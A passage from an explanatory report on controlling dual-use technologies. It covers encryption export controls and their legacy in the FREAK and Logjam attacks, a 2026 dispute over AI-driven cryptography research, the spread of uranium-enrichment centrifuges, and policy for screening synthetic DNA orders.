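The Clinton administration had more success abroad for a while. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to lift export controls on mass-market encryption products with keys up to 64 bits, which implied controls on anything stronger. Sweden agreed only after a reported American threat of trade sanctions. But members could apply the agreement as they wished, and several governments soon said they favored liberal exports. A report to the European Parliament also drew attention to Echelon, a network through which the United States and its English-speaking allies intercepted commercial satellite traffic, and this gave European governments that had disagreed about encryption a shared reason to want wider use of it.

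On 16 September 1999, with a bill to end most of the controls on its way to the floor of the House, Vice President Gore announced that the administration would relax them itself. This kept Congress from taking away the administration's power to set the rules. Under the regulations of 14 January 2000, key length largely ceased to determine whether a product could be exported. Companies could export "retail" products, those sold widely and in large volume, after a single government review. Anyone could post freely available source code online after notifying the Commerce Department. Companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments or to export equipment for protecting national telephone networks.

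In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, because national communication systems were the main target of American interception. NSA approved the change knowing it would make some traffic unreadable. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress supported him.

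### Did the controls fail?

Most accounts say that the inputs to encryption did become commodities. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used methods stronger than DES. The expertise was international too. Schneier noted in *International Cryptography* (1999) that ten of the fifteen designs submitted to replace DES came from outside the United States. In October 2000 the US government chose a design by two Belgians.

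But a count of products is weak evidence of how many people used them, and only about a fifth of the foreign products were clearly stronger than DES. Diffie and Landau criticized the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a large exporter, so they had good reason to call the policy futile. Yet they conclude that, over fifty years, it "succeeded for forty of those years". Success was easy for much of that time because few people outside government wanted encryption. Even in the 1990s, when success was harder, the controls held back strong encryption in the products that most people used.

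The export rules worked mainly through their effect on the American market, where no law limited encryption. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one elsewhere cost more, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker product. The two versions also had to work together. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere or left encryption out. Adding it later was difficult because security works well only when engineers design it in from the start.

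Reinhold calls the controls futile because anyone could download PGP, but he also blames them for leading mass-market software companies to ignore security. Both claims can be true because the controls affected different users differently. By the early 1990s, a drug cartel or a foreign ministry could get strong encryption with a little effort, so the controls no longer denied it to determined adversaries. Most people, however, used whatever came with their computers, so the controls still affected them. An agency that scans huge volumes of traffic benefits when most of it is unencrypted, partly because the few encrypted messages then stand out.

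How much the controls delayed encryption is much less certain. Diffie and Landau also blame its low use on technical difficulty and weak demand, since a secure telephone is of little use until other people have one. Adoption after 2000 suggests that these obstacles were serious. Encrypted pages reached half of all pages loaded in the Firefox browser only around the start of 2017, seventeen years after the controls on retail products ended. The export rules probably delayed strong encryption in common software by several years, but they cannot explain all of the slow adoption.

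### The cost that appeared in 2015

In the 1990s, web servers had to communicate with both American browsers and exported ones, which the rules limited to weak codes. Programmers therefore gave servers a strong mode and an "export" mode, which used 512-bit public keys. The export mode was no longer needed after 2000, but many servers still had it fifteen years later.

In March 2015 researchers at Inria, Microsoft and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening request so that it requested export encryption. The server then sent a 512-bit key, and many browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted it because of a programming error, even though they had requested a strong one. The attacker could work out the matching private key in about seven hours, for roughly $100 of rented computing. Since many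 servers kept using the same weak key, one calculation could expose many connections. More than a third of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the one hosting NSA's public website.

Logjam, which another group announced that May, used a similar trick against a different method of agreeing on keys. David Adrian and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that many servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation for that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute. This exposed 7 percent of the million most popular websites.

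Nobody has shown that criminals used either flaw on a large scale, and software companies soon released fixes. But the weak encryption that American officials had required so that they could read foreign messages ended up endangering American websites.

### The dispute of December 2026

Encryption became a concern for NSA again in 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses in it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found flaws in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. The flaws posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, NSA had urged a faster move to those standards. The agency had tried to keep strong encryption out of ordinary products in the 1990s. It was now telling people to adopt stronger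 encryption while trying to restrict research on how to break the old kind.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google had paused too and that NSA was considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied, and reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

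The companies said in their statement that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such research should proceed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the work instead.

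The NSA has more leverage now than it had over professors in the 1970s, because the research depends on models that only a few companies have. That advantage may be brief. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. A rival that close could find the same flaws before Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their systems to the new standards, which they expect to do in the first half of 2027. Using those flaws to break real encryption might still take a huge amount of computing.

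Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports disclosing attacks carefully, so that people have time to fix vulnerable systems, but opposes slowing the search for new attacks. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories, and that a pause would not stop adversaries from making them.

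## Gas centrifuges for uranium enrichment

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium, and enrichment was the chokepoint for one of the two routes to a nuclear weapon. In 1960, the United States tried to keep gas centrifuge technology secret, although it had just published reports on how the machine worked.

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a nuclear explosion, and less than 1 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. The two are hard to separate because they are chemically almost identical and nearly equal in weight. The other material used to make bombs is plutonium, which forms inside reactors. Most of the first nuclear powers relied on plutonium because a basic reactor was simpler to build than an enrichment plant.

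### From vast plants to small ones

The Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, tried centrifuges but gave them up, partly because the trial models kept breaking down. It turned to gaseous diffusion, which was more reliable but needed huge plants. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The early American enrichment effort used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, while a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

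Diffusion plants were easy to control because few countries could afford one and none could hide it. A centrifuge plant, however, draws little power and gives off little heat, so satellites have trouble finding it. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned in 1960 that operating such a plant would produce no easily detected effects.

The centrifuge is a clear case of substitution. The United States kept its lead in diffusion plants, but other countries no longer needed diffusion to enrich uranium. Nobody could know in advance which substitute would succeed. Lasers can also enrich uranium, but the United States abandoned its laser program in 1999 after spending 27 years and more than $2 billion on it, as Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*.

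American policy also gave other countries a reason to want centrifuges, as Kemp describes in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). To slow the spread of plutonium, the United States promoted reactors that were poor at making it, but those reactors needed enriched uranium. In the 1950s and 1960s, countries could in practice buy this fuel only from major nuclear powers. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared it could not meet demand, and its customers became more interested in enriching their own uranium.

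### A secret that came too late

The United States first refused a centrifuge sale in 1954, when Brazil tried to buy three machines from a firm in occupied West Germany. The machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but the State Department judged the sale "contrary to U.S. interests," and the occupation authorities blocked it, according to Burr (2015) in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*.

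By then Soviet laboratories had a much better machine. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet army had captured in the war, helped solve the problems that the Manhattan Project had failed to solve. The Soviet Union released Zippe and other prisoners in 1956, and they left knowing the design. West Germany hired two of them, and Dutch engineers learned the basics from one at a conference. In 1958 the AEC brought Zippe to the University of Virginia to reproduce the Soviet machine.

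The AEC kept its own centrifuge research secret but released Zippe's reports to the public between 1958 and 1960, because it doubted that the Soviet design had much potential and because classifying a foreigner's work was inconvenient. This fits Collingridge's dilemma well, since secrecy would have been easiest when the agency saw little reason for it.

The agency soon changed its mind. In February 1960 Union Carbide, which managed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimated how long countries would take to make weapons material with centrifuges. It gave an industrial country such as Sweden about 5 years and a country with limited industry, such as Brazil, about 6.5. A non-industrial country such as Egypt would need about 8 years and help from an industrial one. McCone doubted that anyone could keep the technology secret but thought secrecy "worth trying."

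In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their centrifuge research. The West Germans worried that secrecy would make them appear to be working on weapons, and they were furious when details of the talks leaked to an American trade publication. The effort to hide the centrifuge drew public attention to it, and the New York Times put the story on its front page in October 1960.

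The Americans guarded the later research closely. Burr notes that by late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. But Zippe's reports were already abroad. Israel, France, China and Australia started centrifuge programs in the 1960s, and Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil followed in the 1970s. According to Kemp's chapter, almost all of these programs started from the reports.

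### Urenco and the Khan network

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty on 4 March 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and in 1971 their industrial partners founded a company, Urenco, to sell enrichment, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Keeping the technology secret now depended on the staff of a commercial business and its contractors in three countries.

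One of those staff was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Khan copied centrifuge designs and collected the names of suppliers. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* describes how Khan used the designs and European contacts to build the plant that fueled Pakistan's first bomb. Pakistan needed the contacts because it still had to buy equipment abroad, which it did through secret purchasing networks.

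Khan later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and offered it to Iraq and Syria. Libya bought a kit for an entire enrichment plant in 1997, and also received plans for a bomb. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and that December the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to give up the program.

Kemp thinks it is mostly wrong to describe Khan, as many do, as the person who spread the centrifuge around the world. The stolen drawings were incomplete and showed an advanced machine that was hard to make, and Kemp argues that Pakistan would probably have made faster progress with a simpler machine of its own. Khan's customers got the same troublesome design. Burr is more cautious and says it is disputed whether Khan gave Iran a meaningful head start. Good help could speed a program up, however. Iraq's centrifuge work made little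 progress until several disaffected German engineers joined it.

Buying from Khan also exposed his customers, because Western intelligence agencies were watching his network. The United States got a disproportionate share of what it knew about Libya's program from tracking Libya's purchases, and knew little or nothing about the work inside the country.

### Longer control lists

Governments responded to these failures by controlling more goods. In the mid-1970s the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. Most histories attribute the group's formation to India's nuclear test. But Myron Kratzer, an American official who worked on the issue at the time, told Kemp that Brazil's nuclear program was the main reason and that the test mostly helped conclude talks already under way.

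The group published its first list in 1978, covering goods made specifically for nuclear use. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons program. In 1992 the group added a second list of dual-use goods, including some machine tools. Many governments also adopted "catch-all" rules, which require a licence for any product, listed or not, if the exporter has reason to believe it will help a weapons program. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every member state to set up export controls.

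As the control lists grew, they covered more of what ordinary factories use, while factories everywhere were improving. Kemp explained in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the tools a centrifuge program needed were state of the art in the 1950s, but that modern industry has moved well beyond them. Supercomputers could still be controlled because new military uses sometimes required faster machines than ordinary industry used. But a basic centrifuge of 1950s design can still make material for a bomb, so the requirement stayed fixed and ordinary industry would eventually meet it.

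Catch-all rules avoid the need to list every part, but they work only if someone already suspects the buyer. A manufacturer of common goods may not know that a sale to a particular customer needs a licence, and the customer can hide behind a front company. Governments must also agree that a program is for weapons, which is difficult when the same plant can make reactor fuel.

### Kemp's argument

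Kemp (2014) concluded in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. If so, export controls cannot stop a determined government.

The main evidence is historical. Kemp's chapter counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 17 of which began with small, simple machines. Fourteen developed them to a level suitable for making weapons without foreign assistance. (Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the number as 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a discussion of Kemp's article.) The American and British programs of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff, most with modest educations and no relevant experience, and each had a machine ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's program,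 the slowest on record, took almost six years but never had more than six people. The unaided programs with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11.

Kemp chose countries that had acquired centrifuges, so these figures show how long success took but not how often attempts succeeded. Most of the quick programs were also in rich industrial countries. Modern computers and published research should help a poorer country today, but the claim about "nearly any" state still goes beyond what these cases support. After developing a centrifuge that is ready for mass production, a government must still make many of them, run them together reliably and build a weapon.

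Kemp's evidence that centrifuge programs are hard to detect is stronger.

| Country | How long the program stayed hidden |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Until about 34 years after its first large plant opened |
| China | A spy's tip in the 1970s stayed unconfirmed for almost two decades |
| Libya | About 16 years |
| Iran | No more than six years |
| Iraq | About four years, until it disclosed the program after losing a war |

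The two programs that stayed hidden longest worked largely on their own, in countries that American intelligence was watching intensely. Iran and Libya bought from the black market, which gave intelligence agencies purchases to track. Kemp concludes from this that if governments succeed in shutting down the smugglers, the next country may develop its own centrifuges and stay hidden.

### Hymans and the projects that stalled

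Nuclear weapons projects have become slower, which is a reason to doubt that centrifuges are so easy to build. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, examined the 17 projects in which a country's leaders had clearly committed to getting a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, taking about 17 years, and Iran's was still unresolved.

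Hymans, a political scientist, blames the failures on bad management. The early projects let scientists and engineers make technical decisions. Many later ones were run by governments in which a strongman could overrule the experts, reward flatterers and demand impossible deadlines. Lack of money does not explain the failures, since the countries that failed had higher average incomes at the start than those that succeeded.

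Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Libya did even worse, and inspectors who came to remove the equipment it had bought found much of it still in the original packing crates. In 1960, Union Carbide thought a non-industrial country with outside help would need about eight years, but Libya had help and gave up after more than sixteen. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to train in Western laboratories, and thousands of its technical workers chose to stay abroad.

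China is a difficult case for this theory. By its logic, Mao Zedong should have ruined the weapons project, yet China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the scientists from politics. That may be right, but it is easy to find good management in a project after it has succeeded. Hymans also counts a project as unsuccessful if the government shut it down for any reason. Some governments may have stopped because an ally threatened them or because they no longer wanted a bomb, and better managers would not have changed those decisions.

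Kemp agrees with Hymans that a country must know how to run a research program, and accepts that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. But Kemp expects a lack of this skill to stop only a few countries, while Hymans expects it to slow most of those likely to try. A government deciding whether to rely on export controls should probably worry about competent states that work quietly, because they are the least dependent on foreign parts and the hardest to catch.

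### Why there are still only nine nuclear powers

Kemp's list of 20 countries includes all nine that have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa, which built some and gave them up. The other ten never had any: Australia, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Iraq, Italy, Japan, Libya, the Netherlands and Sweden. Pakistan is the only country whose first bomb used uranium enriched in centrifuges. The other nuclear powers made their first bombs with plutonium or with uranium enriched in other ways.

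Bad management cannot explain why Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have no bomb. Kemp thinks most capable countries are satisfied with knowing that they could build one. They have good relations with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, and a bomb would put those relations at risk. American pressure ended weapons programs in Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on the United States for their security, but similar pressure failed with Pakistan and Iran, which did not depend on it.

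The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, at about the time projects began to slow down. Members other than the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to build nuclear weapons and agree to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. Hymans gives the treaty little credit for the slowdown, because inspections were weak until the early 1990s and the countries that cheated failed anyway. That is a good argument about the cheats, but the treaty may also have kept other countries from trying. Jenkins thinks members value the treaty because they do not want an arms race with their neighbors. He
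 counts nine members known or suspected to have broken the rules, and says all but Iraq and Syria stopped well short of a weapon. This is too generous, since North Korea joined the treaty, left it and tested a bomb in 2006.

Hymans also points out that tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea did not set off a rush of new nuclear powers. But India's 1974 test did spur Pakistan's weapons program, so the danger of one country's bomb leading to another's was real.

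Force has a mixed record. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007 and seems to have ended the program, because Syria had relied on North Korea and could not rebuild alone. After Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, Iraq's scientists worked harder on a weapon, and the country turned to centrifuges without being detected. Sabotage can also buy time. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed centrifuges in Iran around 2010, but Iran replaced them, as a country that has learned to make its own centrifuges usually can.

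### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, during a 12-day war. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at "maybe a few months," but President Trump and other officials rejected that assessment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. RTÉ reported that an Israeli military spokesman claimed a delay of several years.

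The lower estimate now looks too low for the plants. In May 2026, after a second round of fighting that began in February, a research institute found that Iran's main enrichment plants were still badly damaged and detected no rebuilding or new enrichment, according to Iran International. Hymans had warned in 2013 that bombing might speed Iran up by rallying its scientists behind the government. No public evidence of that has appeared, but inspectors have not been able to check.

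On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has told the agency that it cannot discuss inspections while the United States is threatening to attack (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

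The strikes destroyed equipment but probably not the uranium that Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for several bombs if enriched further. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* judged in early 2026 that the stockpile was likely intact but inaccessible. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) explains that the IAEA's figure dates from 13 June 2025 and that the agency cannot establish how much uranium there is now or where it is.

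### Controlling the material and the demand

Negotiations with Iran now concern this uranium as much as the machines that enriched it. Trump demanded that Iran hand it over and threatened to send troops to get it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*. In June 2026 the two governments announced an agreement to end the war. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports that the ceasefire broke down two weeks later but talks continued. In early December Iran's mission in Vienna said that no treaty limits enrichment to 3 percent, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026).

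Weapons-grade uranium is a better target for control than centrifuge parts. It has few civilian uses, and inspectors can weigh it, seal it or arrange for its removal. Improvements in ordinary industry do not make it common. But removing one stockpile helps only if the country cannot secretly make another, so the missing plant at Isfahan matters.

Other proposals would reduce the number of countries with a peaceful reason to enrich. An international fuel bank could guarantee supplies to countries that agree not to build their own plants, or several countries could own a plant together. Kemp doubts that either would stop a government that wants a bomb. The market already supplies reactor fuel reliably to most countries, so they would gain little from a guarantee. A country that fears political pressure from its suppliers may not trust an international bank either. Joint ownership could make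 matters worse by giving the host country experience with centrifuges and a respectable reason to study them.

Jenkins stresses that Kemp would keep export controls. They can still force a country to spend time solving engineering problems, and they can keep it from getting the best machines. But Kemp would put more effort into addressing the reasons governments want nuclear weapons, mainly fear of stronger enemies and the desire for status. That could mean security guarantees for threatened countries and smaller arsenals for the existing nuclear powers.

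Libya gave up its program in return for an end to major sanctions and better relations with the West, though such bargains can also fail. North Korea accepted promises of aid and security in 1994, but the agreement did not remove its reasons for wanting a bomb, and the country later resumed its weapons program.

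## Made-to-order DNA

A laboratory can order DNA online, whereas a country that wants enriched uranium has to build a plant. DNA carries genetic instructions in a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases. Most DNA has two matching strands, so biologists usually give its length in base pairs. A customer sends a synthesis company the sequence of bases as text, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms, which use the DNA for work such as developing vaccines.

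Scientists have published the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses, and nobody can take those back. Someone who wanted to misuse a virus used to need a sample of it, which is especially hard to get for smallpox because it no longer exists in nature. Now they might have the virus's genetic material made instead. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the key chokepoint because it is the step where a digital sequence becomes physical material. A company that performs this step can check what it is making and who wants it.

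### Poliovirus and horsepox

In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The virus paralyzed or killed mice. Few virologists were surprised, because in 1981 two researchers had regenerated poliovirus from a DNA copy. But that DNA had been copied from real poliovirus, while the Stony Brook team needed only published data and commercially available DNA. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), Eckard Wimmer, one of the three, meant the work as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing."

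Viruses in the smallpox family have much larger genomes than poliovirus, and experts had considered them too difficult to synthesize. In 2017 a Canadian team led by David Evans announced that it had made one of them, horsepox, and published the work in January 2018. Horsepox does not harm people, but the concern was that the same approach would probably work for smallpox. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* quotes one expert's estimate that a small team of scientists could synthesize smallpox for as little as $100,000. That figure is a guess about work that nobody has reported doing, and it assumes trained scientists. Even if it is several times too low, it is far below the $20 million that Kemp gave for a small centrifuge plant.

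The companies that supplied the horsepox DNA broke no rules. They were looking for sequences from regulated pathogens, and horsepox was not one.

### How fast the price has fallen

Rob Carlson compiled the best-known record of DNA prices, and his graphs of them are called "Carlson curves." In *On DNA and Transistors*, he reported that GenScript, which claimed to be the world's largest seller of synthetic genes, charged $0.34 per base pair in 2014. In January 2026, the American company Elegen advertised list prices as low as $0.07 per base pair, less than half the $0.15 it had advertised earlier (Elegen, 2026). At these prices, a gene of 1,000 base pairs cost about $340 in 2014 and as little as $70 in 2026.

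Over the roughly 11.5 years from mid-2014 to January 2026, the price was multiplied by an average of $(0.07/0.34)^{1/11.5}$ = 0.87 each year, a fall of 13 percent a year. The true rate may be lower, because Elegen's figure is one company's lowest price for one kind of product. Carlson also thought $0.34 was "much too high" and suspected that GenScript had counted both strands, which would make the comparable price $0.17 and the fall only 7 percent a year.

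Either rate is slow by the standards of computing. In the model of the closing window, a buyer with a fixed budget who could afford only a tenth of the DNA needed would wait 17 years at the faster rate and 30 at the slower one. But even the 2014 price was within reach of a modest organization, so price does not keep most buyers from dangerous DNA. The falling price matters more for its effect on sellers. Carlson noted on the blog synthesis.cc (2022) that companies have often sold synthetic DNA for less than it cost to make. The market was also small, with worldwide sales of synthetic genes totaling $137 million in 2014, of which GenScript had about a quarter. Companies in that position have little money for checking their customers.

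### How screening works

The company screens both the customer and the order. It confirms the customer's identity and institution, compares the name with government lists of banned buyers and looks for warning signs such as an unusual method of payment. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or ask the customer for more information. Many matches are harmless because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless ones.

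Some companies were screening orders by the early 2000s, but many were not. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA, 78 base pairs out of about 185,000, and had it sent to a house in London. The industry was already worried about clumsy regulation. In 2004 Congress had made it a crime to synthesize smallpox without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus with more than 85 percent of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine, so companies feared that filling an innocent order could be a serious felony.

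In 2009 the industry argued over how thorough screening should be. One group of companies wanted a human expert to examine every suspicious match. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. The automatic check would be faster and cheaper but would miss more. Critics objected, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose voluntary protocol requires expert review. Members also keep records for eight years and sell DNA from regulated pathogens only to legitimate laboratories.

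Deciding what belongs on the list is still difficult. The US National Academies concluded in 2010 that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous. Regulators therefore relied on lists of known pathogens, which left out some threats, including new ones, and covered many harmless genes found in listed organisms. Later American rules moved toward listing sequences by what they do.

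### Twenty years from proposal to requirement

In 2006 an advisory board told the US government to require common screening standards and to make federally funded scientists buy only from companies that met them. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, because it could update guidance more easily than a law and would not need a new regulatory office. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the guidance in October 2010, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the first of its kind from any national government. The guidance covered only double-stranded DNA and recommended checks that could detect a sequence of concern as short as 200 base pairs.

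HHS replaced this guidance in October 2023 with a new version, which was still voluntary. It also covered single-stranded material and RNA, a related molecule that some viruses use instead of DNA. It reduced the screening length to 50 bases and extended the recommendations to harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. It also gave responsibilities to laboratories, resellers and makers of synthesis machines.

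President Biden's executive order on AI, also of October 2023, led to the first real requirement. Under the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), scientists with federal funding would have to buy from companies that declared that they screened. At first, nobody would check those declarations. The agencies responsible for writing standards and testing the companies had not finished either job when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

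The purchasing rule was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later Trump signed another order that required agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to plan for screening of privately funded research too. The replacement came fifteen months late. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who did not know which rules applied or whether the 2023 guidance was still in force.

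The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded laboratories will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 bases or more with software or services that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. Laboratories that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation.

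This delay does not fit Collingridge's dilemma very well. Officials and scientists recognized the danger while the industry was still small, and by 2007 they had most of the policy options that governments are now adopting. They disagreed about how serious the risk was, and they did not want to burden useful research. Voluntary screening also seemed to be working. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most companies followed the guidance.

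The main weakness of the 2026 policy is that it applies only to people who take federal research money. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Both chambers of Congress are considering bills. The Senate bill, introduced by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in January 2026, would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for a mandatory system in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Major American synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation.

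Britain published guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require every business selling synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual worldwide revenue. The law would also cover synthesis machines. The proposal was still under consideration in 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins expected the EU to adopt it in 2027.

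### Suppliers who do not screen

A company that skips screening saves money. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) found that some American suppliers and many foreign ones don't screen, which gives them an advantage over companies that do. This advantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. If checking an order cost $10, that would have been 3 percent of the price of the 1,000-base-pair gene above in 2014, but 14 percent of Elegen's lowest price for it in 2026. Companies told HHS in 2020 that the cost of experts was rising as a share of the price of DNA.

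Commoditization weakens this control even when the number of suppliers stays the same, because it makes suppliers that screen less able to compete. The US government can partly correct this by directing its large research budget toward companies that screen. But NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to join them.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the market is outside the system. In 2017 the consortium estimated that its members had about 80 percent of the world market. Dangerous orders would not necessarily be spread evenly among suppliers, so this figure could overstate the protection. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) that many suppliers, especially in poorer countries, work where no rule requires screening. China has no national screening policy, although two of its large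 suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, have joined the consortium. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Janika and Tessa set a goal that by 2030 more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines will screen both orders and customers.

Screening is getting cheaper. A project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019 offers free software that compares orders with a database while both are encrypted, so customers can keep their designs secret and nobody can use the database to find dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science also gives away open-source screening software. These tools cut the cost of examining sequences, but a company must still pay someone to investigate a questionable customer.

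The size of the American market should also help. Buyers in the United States make about 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases, so foreign suppliers would lose a lot of business if they could not sell there. Mehta and Hopkins think that American requirements could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. This seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for a small company that sells only in its own country. The reduction also depends on Congress extending the rules to private buyers.

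### Machines in the buyer's laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. If these machines become good and cheap enough to replace mail order for most work, the company that now examines each order will no longer be involved in that work. In the Federal Register (2023) notice of its revised guidance, HHS described benchtop synthesizers as "increasingly common in modern laboratories" and listed them as one of its reasons for the revision.

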